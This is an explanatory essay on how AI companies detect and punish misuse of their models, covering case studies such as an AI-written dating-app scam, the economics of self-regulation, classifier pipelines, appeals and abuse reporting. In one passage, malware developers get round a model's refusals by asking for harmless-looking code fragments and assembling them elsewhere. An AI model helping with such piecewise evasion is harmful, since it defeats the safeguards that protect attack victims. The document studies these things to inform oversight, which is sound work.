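# Self-policing by AI companies when public enforcement cannot keep pace

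## What is platform self-policing, and why does AI misuse depend on it?

Self-policing is an AI company's effort to find and stop people who misuse its models. AI misuse means using an AI system to cause harm, for example through fraud, hacking, making sexual images of people who never consented, or weapons work. The company writes the rules of use, watches for breaches, closes accounts and decides whether to call the police. Public enforcement, meaning detection and punishment by police, regulators, prosecutors and courts, covers much of the same conduct but often comes later or not at all. People disagree about how far to rely on self-policing, and on what conditions.

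*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an example. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote. About three-quarters of the profiles were artificial. The rest belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video calls. The targets, who were in the United States, bought coins in the app to keep messaging. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 recipients.

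Anthropic banned the accounts. Getting there took several decisions, and the company made all of them alone:

- **What counts as misuse.** The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic judged the business behind them to be a scam. The studio had also broken Anthropic's rule against use from China, which would have been reason enough to close the accounts without any fraud.
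- **How hard to look.** Neither the deception nor the payments showed inside any single conversation. A reviewer reading chats one at a time would mostly have seen role-play.
- **Whom to ban.** Anthropic closed a fleet of throwaway organizations as well as accounts that the studio's employees held directly.
- **Whom to tell.** Anthropic informed the other AI labs whose models the studio used, and gave Apple and Google details of the app publishers. It names no police force or regulator in this case, although it writes of its cases in general that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". It does not mention contacting the 25,000 people.

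The only public account of all this is the company's own. Had Anthropic looked less hard, few people outside it could have known.

### Two layers of policing

The phrase "AI companies police themselves" can mean that a company polices its users, as Anthropic did with its ban, or that the industry polices its companies. An industry body would be doing the latter if it checked whether Anthropic looks hard enough for dating scams and fined it if not. Writers on AI often use the same words for both. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, complains that the industry has repeatedly promised to police itself, from a safety summit in Seoul in 2024 to a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026. Her complaint is about how companies build and test their models, so a company could break all of those promises and still have an excellent fraud team.

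The two layers also fail in different ways. A company that polices its users badly misses fraudsters or closes innocent customers' accounts. If nobody polices the company, it can keep making these mistakes for years without facing consequences. The usual terms divide between the two layers as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-policing | A company's own detection and punishment of rule-breaking by its users or staff | A supermarket bars a shoplifter from its stores |
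| Self-regulation | Rules that an industry writes for its member companies and enforces on them | The Hollywood studios' trade association runs the age ratings on its members' films |
| Self-regulatory organization (SRO) | A private body, usually with funding from its members, that writes rules for them, inspects them and disciplines them | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) fines a US brokerage firm that misleads a client |
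| Co-regulation | An arrangement in which law sets duties and private bodies work out or enforce the detail under public supervision | British law requires a yearly roadworthiness test for most cars; private garages carry it out, and a government agency authorizes and checks the garages |
| Public backstop | A public authority able to inspect, overrule or punish when private policing fails | A health inspector closes a restaurant whose own kitchen checks have failed |

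These arrangements can be combined. For example, FINRA is an SRO with the Securities and Exchange Commission as its public backstop. The dating-app case involved self-policing and, as far as outsiders can tell, none of the other arrangements in the table.

### Why public enforcement lags

Fraud and hacking are already crimes in most countries, so in principle the police themselves could have found the dating apps. In practice, police face five obstacles: the volume of cases, their speed, access to company records, national borders, and a shortage of staff and money.

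The best recent numbers on volume come from Japan, whose data-protection regulator counts the leaks companies report after someone breaks into their systems. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent trends in such leaks, lists 166 reports for April 2026, 303 for September and 830 for the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in those 16 days. Companies filed 1,256 reports in all of fiscal 2025, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

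It is less certain how much of the jump comes from AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the Commission's table doesn't list causes. The table also counts reports, not attacks, and when someone breaks into a contractor that holds another firm's data, both companies may report it. A December Nippon.com headline, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that such breaches are increasing. But the count also leaves out reports made through other ministries, such as those from banks and telecoms companies. Even if double reporting made up half of October's figure and none of September's, the daily rate would have more than doubled in a month, which is a faster rise than police forces plan for.

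Volume also makes it harder for the police to connect related cases, a problem the Japanese figures do not capture. Victims of the dating apps would have come to the police one by one, if they came at all, each with a loss probably too small to investigate and no way of knowing about the other 25,000. Only a platform between the scammers and their victims could see the pattern.

Some of these crimes are over before anyone could file a complaint. Anthropic describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of one software provider, in about 34 hours. *UK cyber agency seeing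 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers can now find an exposed digital key in minutes, when they might once have overlooked it for years. Earlier that month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of the "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

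The NCSC did not quantify the marked rise it reported, and two of its other findings are reasons not to rely too heavily on AI companies. It found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks, and judged that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the victims' own IT departments, whoever does the policing. It also attributed the attackers' low costs to attack software combined with either illegally resold model access or cheap open models. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine, where no company can stop them by closing an account.

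When a company runs the model, it also holds the evidence. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had possible military or harmful uses. Nobody without the stored conversations could have run that search. Anthropic concludes that AI providers will keep gaining a view of real-world threats that governments lack. The company has an interest in presenting itself as indispensable, but this conclusion is hard to dispute unless a law gives governments access to the records.

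Governments have no guaranteed access to AI models, let alone to the records of what people do with them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release but has no legal power to make a company hand one over (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained early access after 17 days.

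National borders also make public enforcement harder. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it traced to Russia, where it does not offer its service. The operators, who had disguised their location, were running a covert influence campaign across Latin America, focused particularly on the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. They worked through a front "think tank" whose local employees apparently did not know who employed them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI also passed information to the relevant authorities. A Bolivian prosecutor would have needed to obtain records from an American company and suspects from Russia, whereas OpenAI could ban the accounts without a warrant or an extradition treaty. But OpenAI had no power over the operators beyond their accounts, and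 they are presumably still at work.

Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing center at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs, or about 210 times as much. The comparison needs some care because she is arguing for tougher regulation and the two bodies do different work: drugmakers must satisfy the FDA, while AI companies take part in the center's tests voluntarily. Other reports are consistent with her view that the center is weak. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division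 that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In Brussels, the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to *The New York Times*, as cited in Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026).

These bodies examine AI models and the companies that make them, not fraudsters, so their budgets show how well governments can watch the companies. The Japanese and British figures are about people who attack other people. Public enforcement falls short in both areas, and more money for a testing center would do little to directly help a police force with 52 new breaches a day.

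### Is the slowness a choice?

Some critics argue that governments could keep up but have chosen not to, and much of the evidence above fits that view. A budget of $10 million is a political decision. So was the British institute's 17-day loss of access, which happened because one government asked companies to make another government wait. In Congress, two representatives from opposite parties drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety testing of AI models. By late September it was stalled along with dozens of others, Parekh writes, and the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year. But in June another House committee advanced a bill that would write the testing center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

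Another argument is that governments could use AI to catch up. *AI offers powerful capabilities for global regulatory intelligence* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which Hetzscholdt published with ChatGPT-6 as its stated author, lists tasks that AI could speed up for regulators, such as sorting complaints, spotting anomalies and helping investigators. It cites figures for 2026 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that 35 of 36 member governments surveyed used AI somewhere in their work, but only 12 used it in oversight and accountability. These figures are second-hand, from an essay credited to a chatbot. If they are right, governments have put AI to other uses first, but the reason is unclear. It could be reluctance or a lack of skilled staff, which the same text reports at US federal agencies, citing Congress's auditors.

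Public enforcement is also slow partly by design. A prosecutor has to prove a case in court, and a regulator has to consult before making a rule. Self-policing is fast partly because it skips the protections people expect from the state. A company can close an account on suspicion the same day, and the account holder may have nowhere to appeal.

The critics are right about some of the obstacles but not others. A legislature could fund investigators and give them a right to company records, without which even the best analytical software has nothing to analyze. But it could not make Russia hand over the operators of a fake think tank, or give investigators more time to respond to a theft that takes three hours. In cases like those, the company running the model is often the only party that can act while the crime is still going on.

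## When does a company gain by policing its own users?

A company that could stop a crime on its own service may lose money by doing so. It has to pay people to look for misuse, and a banned customer stops paying. Against that stands whatever the misuse would have cost the company itself in lawsuits, fines, lost business and bad press. If the company cares only about profit, it will act on an account when

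*chance of harm × size of harm × share of the loss that falls on the company > cost of looking + profit lost on the customer*

Society's version drops the third term. Action is worthwhile whenever the expected harm to everyone exceeds the same costs.

In a hypothetical case, closing an account costs a company $2,500, made up of $500 in staff time and $2,000 in lost profit. If the account stays open, it has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and the company has a 10% chance of bearing that loss if it occurs. The total expected harm is $10,000, four times the cost of closing the account, but the company's own expected loss is only $1,000, so it leaves the account open. If its chance of bearing the loss were 25%, the company would break even by closing the account, and at any higher chance it would gain.

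Better detection software would not change the company's decision in the original case, because even if looking were free, the $2,000 of lost profit would outweigh the $1,000. By the same arithmetic, acting on an account benefits society if the account has more than a 0.25% chance of causing the million-dollar harm, but benefits the company only if the chance is above 2.5%. Accounts between those thresholds go unpoliced.

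Neither calculation includes what innocent customers lose. If the company closes 100 accounts like this one, about 99 of the owners would never have hurt anybody. If each closure cost an innocent owner more than about $7,600, society would also do better to leave the accounts open.

### Who bears the loss

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, derive a version of this inequality for a platform that charges businesses a fee for each interaction with a user and can spend money to find and block harmful businesses. If those businesses are too poor or too hard to reach to pay for the damage, the platform looks for them only when the damages it expects to pay on each one exceed the fee it collects, so with no liability it does not look at all. If courts could make the harmful businesses pay in full, those businesses would stay away and platform liability would be unnecessary. Courts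 are far from able to do that to a dating-app studio in China with victims in the United States.

Too much liability also causes problems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harmful business pays the platform $20 per dealing, keeps $5 for itself and causes $50 of expected harm. Blocking it is worth $25 to society, because it prevents $50 of harm but eliminates $25 of income. A platform liable for the full $50 gains $30 from the block, because it ignores the $5 that the business loses, and so it spends too much on finding such businesses. In Hua and Spier's model, the right liability here is $45. Few people would object to a fraudster losing $5, but the argument has more force when the platform cannot tell fraudsters from honest customers and blocks some of each.

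Liability matters less when the people at risk are customers. If they can see how hard the platform works to find harmful users, and they take the whole harm into account, they pay less for a risky service, which gives the platform its own reason to remove those users. This doesn't apply to most AI misuse. The dating apps' targets, for example, were not Anthropic's customers, so they could not respond by switching to another provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is sexual imagery made without consent, which harms victims psychologically and socially without affecting the developer's finances.

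Even a platform that wants a good reputation may tolerate some bad customers. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a marketplace that labels its sellers as trustworthy or not. The platform earns the most when it never mislabels a good seller. Up to a threshold, it earns just as much if it also vouches for some bad sellers, whose sales bring in revenue too. Accurate labels cost nothing in this version of the model. If they cost even a little, the platform would presumably earn more by being lax.

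The company's share of the loss also depends on whether anyone can trace the harm. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) points out that a fine equal to society's whole loss would make a platform's calculation identical to society's. Such a fine suits material that is harmful in itself, such as child sexual abuse images, but it suits disinformation badly, because individuals commit the eventual harm, which is hard to quantify beforehand, and the platform can deny responsibility or point to bans it made afterwards. AI misuse includes both kinds of harm. A fake sexual image of a real person is harmful as soon as someone makes it. In a computer break-in, a model's help may be one step among dozens, and the victim may never learn which model the attackers used.

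Illicit distillation, Anthropic's term for copying Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers, is at the other extreme. The company itself is the victim, so the third term in the inequality is close to one. A purely selfish company would look much harder for distillation than for fraud against strangers. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report doesn't fit that prediction neatly, because its first 142 pages cover hacking, propaganda, surveillance, weapons and scams, and distillation comes last. But page counts reflect what a company wants to publicize, which may differ from where it spends its money.

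The inequality also leaves out some motives if the "loss" includes only money. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, acknowledges that the owners of a closely held private firm may accept lower returns for the sake of the public. Some AI companies could have such owners, but outsiders would struggle to tell them from owners who merely fear regulation, at least until that fear has gone.

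Many people use a model through another business's product, which weakens the supplier's incentive further. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Only the businesses lose money when the model misbehaves. The supplier gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate, which do not capture the whole benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The businesses generally invest more than would maximize their joint profits. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum raises safety, although a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. The paper excludes catastrophic risks and studies safety training, so its findings apply to account bans only by analogy.

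### Paying companies to confess

A regulator that cannot watch every company might try to get companies to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain how this can save money without weakening the law. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the regulator catches one violator in five. A company considering a violation faces an expected fine of $200,000. The regulator then offers to take $200,000, or slightly less, from anyone who confesses. Violators have no reason to refuse, and a company still deciding whether to break the law faces the same $200,000 as before, so the offer deters as many violations.

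Self-reporting reduces the authority's workload. If 30 of 100 companies commit the violation and each inspection costs $10,000, the authority would inspect 20 companies for $200,000 without self-reporting. Once the 30 violators confess, it inspects one in five of the remaining 70, which is 14 inspections for $140,000. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a fixed amount instead of an uncertain one.

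Everything depends on the chance of detection. The table keeps the invented $1 million fine and lets that chance fall.

| Chance that the authority detects a violation | Expected fine, and the most it can charge for a confession | Fine needed to keep the expected fine at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $200 million |
| 0% | $0 | No fine is large enough |

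A violation that earns a company $50,000 is profitable in every row except the first. Confession preserves the deterrence that public detection creates, but when the chance of detection is close to zero, there is almost no deterrence to preserve. Larger fines help only if the company can pay them. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the authority should always do some inspection, and they say that one reason real violators stay silent is that they know they are unlikely to be caught.

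AI companies face a further difficulty, because a company has to know about a failure before it can confess. The violation here would be the company's own, such as failing to watch for fraud when the law requires it. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that does not realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI company that never looks for fraud is in much the same position, and it also saves the money it would have spent looking. A lower penalty for confessing therefore needs to be combined with a penalty for not looking. Even where early reports deter nobody, they may still be useful because they can limit the damage, as when a firm promptly reports a toxic spill.

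### When the industry polices its members

Companies might also agree to watch each other, partly because they share a reputation. After a scandal at one AI company, customers and legislators may trust all of them less. A company that polices its users well therefore also helps its competitors, even if they do not police their own.

Suppose five companies share a reputation, and good policing costs each of them $100,000 a year but is worth $50,000 to every company in the group. A company that polices alone loses $50,000. If all five police, each gains $150,000. But if one stops while the other four continue, it gains $200,000, so each is tempted to stop. An agreement to police holds only if the group can detect a company that stops and impose a penalty, such as expulsion, that costs it more than the extra $50,000 it gains by stopping.

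Displacement, the move of a banned user to another company or to a freely downloadable model, gives the public a second reason to want joint action. If four in five banned users carry on elsewhere, closing the account in the first example prevents $2,000 of expected harm instead of $10,000, which is less than the $2,500 it costs to close the account. The company still saves as much as before, so a ban can benefit the company while doing little for everyone else unless other companies act too.

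A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could supply the missing penalty, but it has interests of its own. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO whose members are brokers. Each broker invests a customer's money and is the only one to learn how the investment turned out, so the broker can falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. Customers can discourage this by offering a bonus for good results, or they can rely on the SRO to investigate bad ones and fine brokers who lied. The less the SRO investigates, the larger the bonus customers have to offer. Brokers receive the bonuses and the SRO serves the brokers, so it investigates too little. It would investigate even less if customers couldn't take their money elsewhere.

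Nobody cheats in this model because customers pay bonuses large enough to prevent it, and weaker enforcement means they must pay larger ones. Victims of AI misuse cannot pay a fraudster to be honest or threaten to take their business away from the AI company. An SRO run by AI companies would therefore have even less reason to be strict than the one in the model.

DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that cares about the customers. Its investigations cost more than the SRO's, but it can see how often the SRO investigates and will make up any shortfall. Customers pay for the investigations, and some of them leave as a result, which hurts the brokers. The SRO therefore does better to investigate as often as the government would have, so the government never has to investigate.

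Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assigned numbers to the model and tested it on 168 people in a Prague laboratory. In their main version, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) left to itself would investigate 32% of bad results, and a government acting alone would investigate 67%. At 32%, the SRO would earn 17 points if the government stayed away, but the government would step in and cut that to 10. The SRO would earn 11 by investigating 67% itself, so the threat of government intervention makes the higher rate better for it by one point.

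Fewer than half of the pairs typically chose the predicted outcome at first, and 50% to 60% did by the last few rounds. Random choice would have produced it 11% of the time. Players in the government's role responded sensibly almost from the start, while those in the SRO's role found it harder to think a step ahead. The experiment supports the model's logic, but it provides little evidence about whether a real government would follow through, because the payoffs made it worthwhile for the players to do so.

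Van Koten and Ortmann's figures also suggest that the SRO has to match a lower rate when public investigation is more expensive. As the government's cost per case rises from 20 to 55 points while the SRO's stays at 10, that rate falls from 67% to 54% in one set of cases and from 94% to 85% in another. If the government could not investigate at all, the SRO would return to the rate it prefers.

The good outcome assumes that the self-regulatory organization (SRO) maximizes its members' welfare and the government maximizes customers' welfare. It also assumes that either can establish the truth by investigating, though the SRO can do so more cheaply. Finally, the government must see the SRO's actual rate of investigation before setting its own, and must have the power and resources to step in.

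*Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) drops the assumption that the government can see in advance how often a self-regulatory organization (SRO) really investigates. The SRO can then announce strict checks and carry out weak ones. In the resulting equilibrium, it investigates nothing and leaves everything to the government. Governments lack the records and staff to take over investigations of AI misuse, so nobody might investigate it. Van Koten proposes a fairly modest remedy, in which a public authority verifies whether the SRO does what it announced and punishes it if not. Van Koten also cites earlier theoretical work by Núñez in which SROs have an incentive to cover up violations they have already found, so the authority would need to check how the SRO handles cases as well as how many it opens.

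Customers can also punish bad behavior by leaving, and a self-regulatory organization (SRO) may weaken that pressure. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) compares reputational penalties, which cost little but can hit honest people who were unlucky, with investigations, which cost more but penalize only proven fraud. An SRO's investigations can replace reputational penalties, to the benefit of its members and the detriment of customers. An industry seal of approval for AI companies might do the same if buyers stopped asking questions once they saw it.

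### Heading off a law

Lenox calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how much an industry has to do voluntarily to avoid regulation. Getting a law passed takes the public time and money, so companies only need to do enough that pushing for one is not worth the effort.

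An industry can give up less to prevent a law when the law is harder to pass. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. Voluntary measures worth a little over $70 million to the public will prevent it, because the law would then add less than the campaign would cost. If the campaign would cost $90 million, measures worth a little over $10 million are enough.

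This is not necessarily bad for the public, which in the first case gets most of the benefit without having to campaign for it. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals as membership of conservation groups rose, which is some evidence that the threat of a law matters. But companies can drop voluntary measures once a law is no longer likely, and by then campaigners may have stopped pushing for one. AI bills have stalled in Congress, so American AI companies may not need to offer much to avoid a law.

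### Conditions to check

These models suggest five conditions under which self-policing is more likely to work. An outsider with access to the right records could check each one.

- Someone other than the company can see violations. One test is how many known cases of misuse first came to light through victims, researchers or the police.
- Enough of the loss falls on the company. Its fines, damages and lost business after known cases can be compared with what the victims lost. In the first example, the company needed to bear the loss in at least one case in four.
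- Exclusion hurts. A banned user should find it hard to come back or to get the same help elsewhere, and a company expelled from an industry body should lose something it values.
- The public threat is credible. A regulator should have the legal power, staff and records to take over, and ideally a recent case in which it did.
- The people who judge cases do not gain from a particular verdict. Their pay and appointment should not depend on the company they are judging, and their record should include decisions that cost it money.

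## How do AI companies detect and punish misuse?

A company can go wrong at every step from writing its rules to reporting publicly on someone who broke them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam center, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a luxury dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist referred the men to people who pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI closed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business account that connected its own software to OpenAI's models. The company does not publish the full history of any single account, but disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are enough to trace the likely path of a worker at such a center.

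### From the rules to the first suspicion

Company staff first decide what counts as misuse when they write the usage policy. OpenAI forbids using its tools for fraud, which is an easy rule to write. Rules for tasks like translating a love letter or building a website are harder, because most customers have ordinary reasons for these tasks but a few use them to commit crimes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this a "gray zone" and says a "meaningful share" of the threats the company finds fall within it. A rule broad enough to cover all such tasks would forbid much of what honest customers pay for.

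At sign-up, the company decides which countries to serve and whose identity to check. In 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. These checks can shut out honest people who have no suitable document and still let some dishonest people in. OpenAI does not serve China, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts whose operators, likely in China, hid their location and used ChatGPT for propaganda.

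Once the worker starts typing, classifiers can scan both the prompts and the model's answers. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely text or an image is to break a rule. Staff set the score at which it blocks a request or flags the account. The model may also refuse on its own, but this has limits. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking malware developers, who then asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

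Blocking also hinders people who defend computer systems, because they often need the same help as attackers. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic blocks some requests outright on its most capable models, such as those for ransomware, and handles riskier requests that could serve either side through a program that verifies security professionals.

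The scam worker's translations might look harmless one at a time, so companies also review patterns across an account and across accounts that seem linked. Some signs are easy to spot, as when one user in the Cambodian network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Complaints can also prompt a review. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with user reports.

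Companies that look for patterns of misuse can pick the wrong pattern. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score, 100, to the hackers behind an espionage campaign that it exposed in November 2025. They had used 30 different attack techniques, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk had used more, so a reviewer who only counted techniques would have ranked those accounts above the spies. Guru and colleagues found that the spies stood out because their software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

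In serious cases a human investigator then reads the conversations, compares them with public information and judges what the user is doing. Investigators may be sure what someone did but not who that person is. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-speaking malware developers who resembled known North Korean hackers, but it could not confirm the link. Investigators can also mistake a security tester or a crime novelist for a criminal.

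### Why most suspects are innocent

Misuse is probably rare among a large company's accounts, so even a good classifier is an unreliable basis for punishment. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which are misused, and its classifier flags 90% of the misused accounts and 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 misused accounts and almost 100,000 others. The table shows how both groups fare in two further checks, using invented error rates.

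| Stage | Misusers | Innocent users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Left after a pattern review that keeps 90% of misusers and clears 99% of innocent users | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Left after a human investigation that keeps 95% of misusers and clears 95% of innocent users | 770 | 50 | 94% |

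If the company banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban 111 innocent people for each misuser. The full process reduces this to about one innocent person for every 15 misusers, but it also lets 230 misusers go, and staff read the conversations of 1,000 innocent people.

The order of the checks matters because human investigation is slow. At four hours per case, investigating the 1,810 accounts left after the pattern review would take about four full-time staff a year, while investigating everyone the classifier flagged would take more than 200 staff.

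Real results are probably worse than the table shows, because it treats each check's mistakes as independent. If the classifier mistakes a fraudster's dialogue in a novel for real fraud, the next check may well make the same mistake for the same reason.

### The ban and the appeal

If the investigator concludes that the worker is running a scam, the company chooses a penalty. In describing its rules against child sexual exploitation, Anthropic lists warnings, changes to the user's prompts and account restrictions, with bans for severe or repeated abuse. A ban can also improve later detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google uses what it learns from closed accounts to improve its classifiers and train Gemini to refuse similar requests.

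The choice is harder when attackers use another customer's account. Anthropic describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole a company's key to an AI service, the code that identifies a paying customer's software. They used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Shutting off the company's account would stop the thieves but also punish the company for being a victim of theft.

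A banned user can appeal, but only to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results for the first half of 2026 on its transparency page. The earlier rows of the table come from the editions issued in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
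| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last row shows that bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, to about 63,000 a day, so software must have made nearly all of those decisions. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic does not explain either change on its page. Faster automated banning may have caught more innocent people, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Besides misuse, the totals include bans for using Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve and for other breaches of its terms.

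The 42,000 reversals are best read as a rough minimum for the number of wrongful bans, because some honest customers give up without appealing and a reviewer may reject a good appeal. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong, but they probably aren't typical, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than a scammer with spare accounts.

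### Telling the authorities

The company next decides whether to inform the police or other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they share what they find with authorities or industry partners in at least some cases. Staying silent may leave victims at risk, but a mistaken referral can lead the police to investigate an innocent person. The pages where Anthropic and OpenAI publish their enforcement figures don't give the total number of fraudsters and hackers they refer, so outsiders cannot tell how often either error happens.

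Child sexual abuse is different because US law requires companies to report suspected cases once they know of them. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes them to the police. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports. About 84% came from comparing uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which is much easier than recognizing new ones. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material.

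OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months, more than eight times as many. The two companies differ in how many people use their products and in what those products can do with images, so the ratio doesn't measure their relative vigilance or how dangerous their users are. One offender can also generate several reports, since OpenAI says it may report the same user or file more than once and includes follow-up reports in its totals.

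Governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations in those six months, 620 requests for other data, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI sent about 160 child-safety reports for every government request it received. A single request can cover many accounts, but the authorities seem to learn about ChatGPT users mostly from OpenAI's own reports, which leaves them dependent on how well the company detects misuse.

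Industry-wide figures show how little a count of reports can mean. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of them after scanning material for training its models, and none of those contained information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon told Bloomberg it deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, "which yields a high percentage of false positives". That setting makes sense for cleaning training data, where a false alarm only removes one picture, but it makes less sense when the alarms go to a clearinghouse that is looking for children in danger.

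According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), more than 145,000 of the remaining reports concerned users who altered abuse files with AI tools, 30,000 concerned attempts to generate such material, and 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed it. Together these make up about one-eighth of the 1.5 million reports. Another 133,000 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. A letter published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society complains that Congress and regulators had long believed the volume of AI-generated abuse material to be far larger than it was.

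NCMEC also names 12 companies that each gave too little information in more than half of their 2025 reports to work out where the offense took place. They include Amazon's AI division, the chatbot companies Character Technologies and xAI, and Invoke AI, which makes image software. NCMEC saw significantly better reports from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. Naming them may have helped, or the companies may already have been improving.

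### What the companies publish

Finally, companies decide what to tell the public. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking and distillation. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and warns that they are not typical. OpenAI published similar cases involving more than 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025.

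Google has published at least four editions of its threat tracker in 2026, most recently on November 16. It also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, which gives it a source of evidence that most AI companies lack. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had planned a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw. Google was confident that they had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but did not think the model was Gemini, so it would not have found the case in Gemini's own records.

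A company that decides which misuse cases to publish can choose ones that serve its interests. The two propaganda campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report attacked American data centers and technology policy, and the second was linked to a network spreading false claims about OpenAI. The company had good reason to expose them, and it said openly that hardly anyone had engaged with them. But it would have had less to gain from publishing a detailed account of a harmful scam it had missed.

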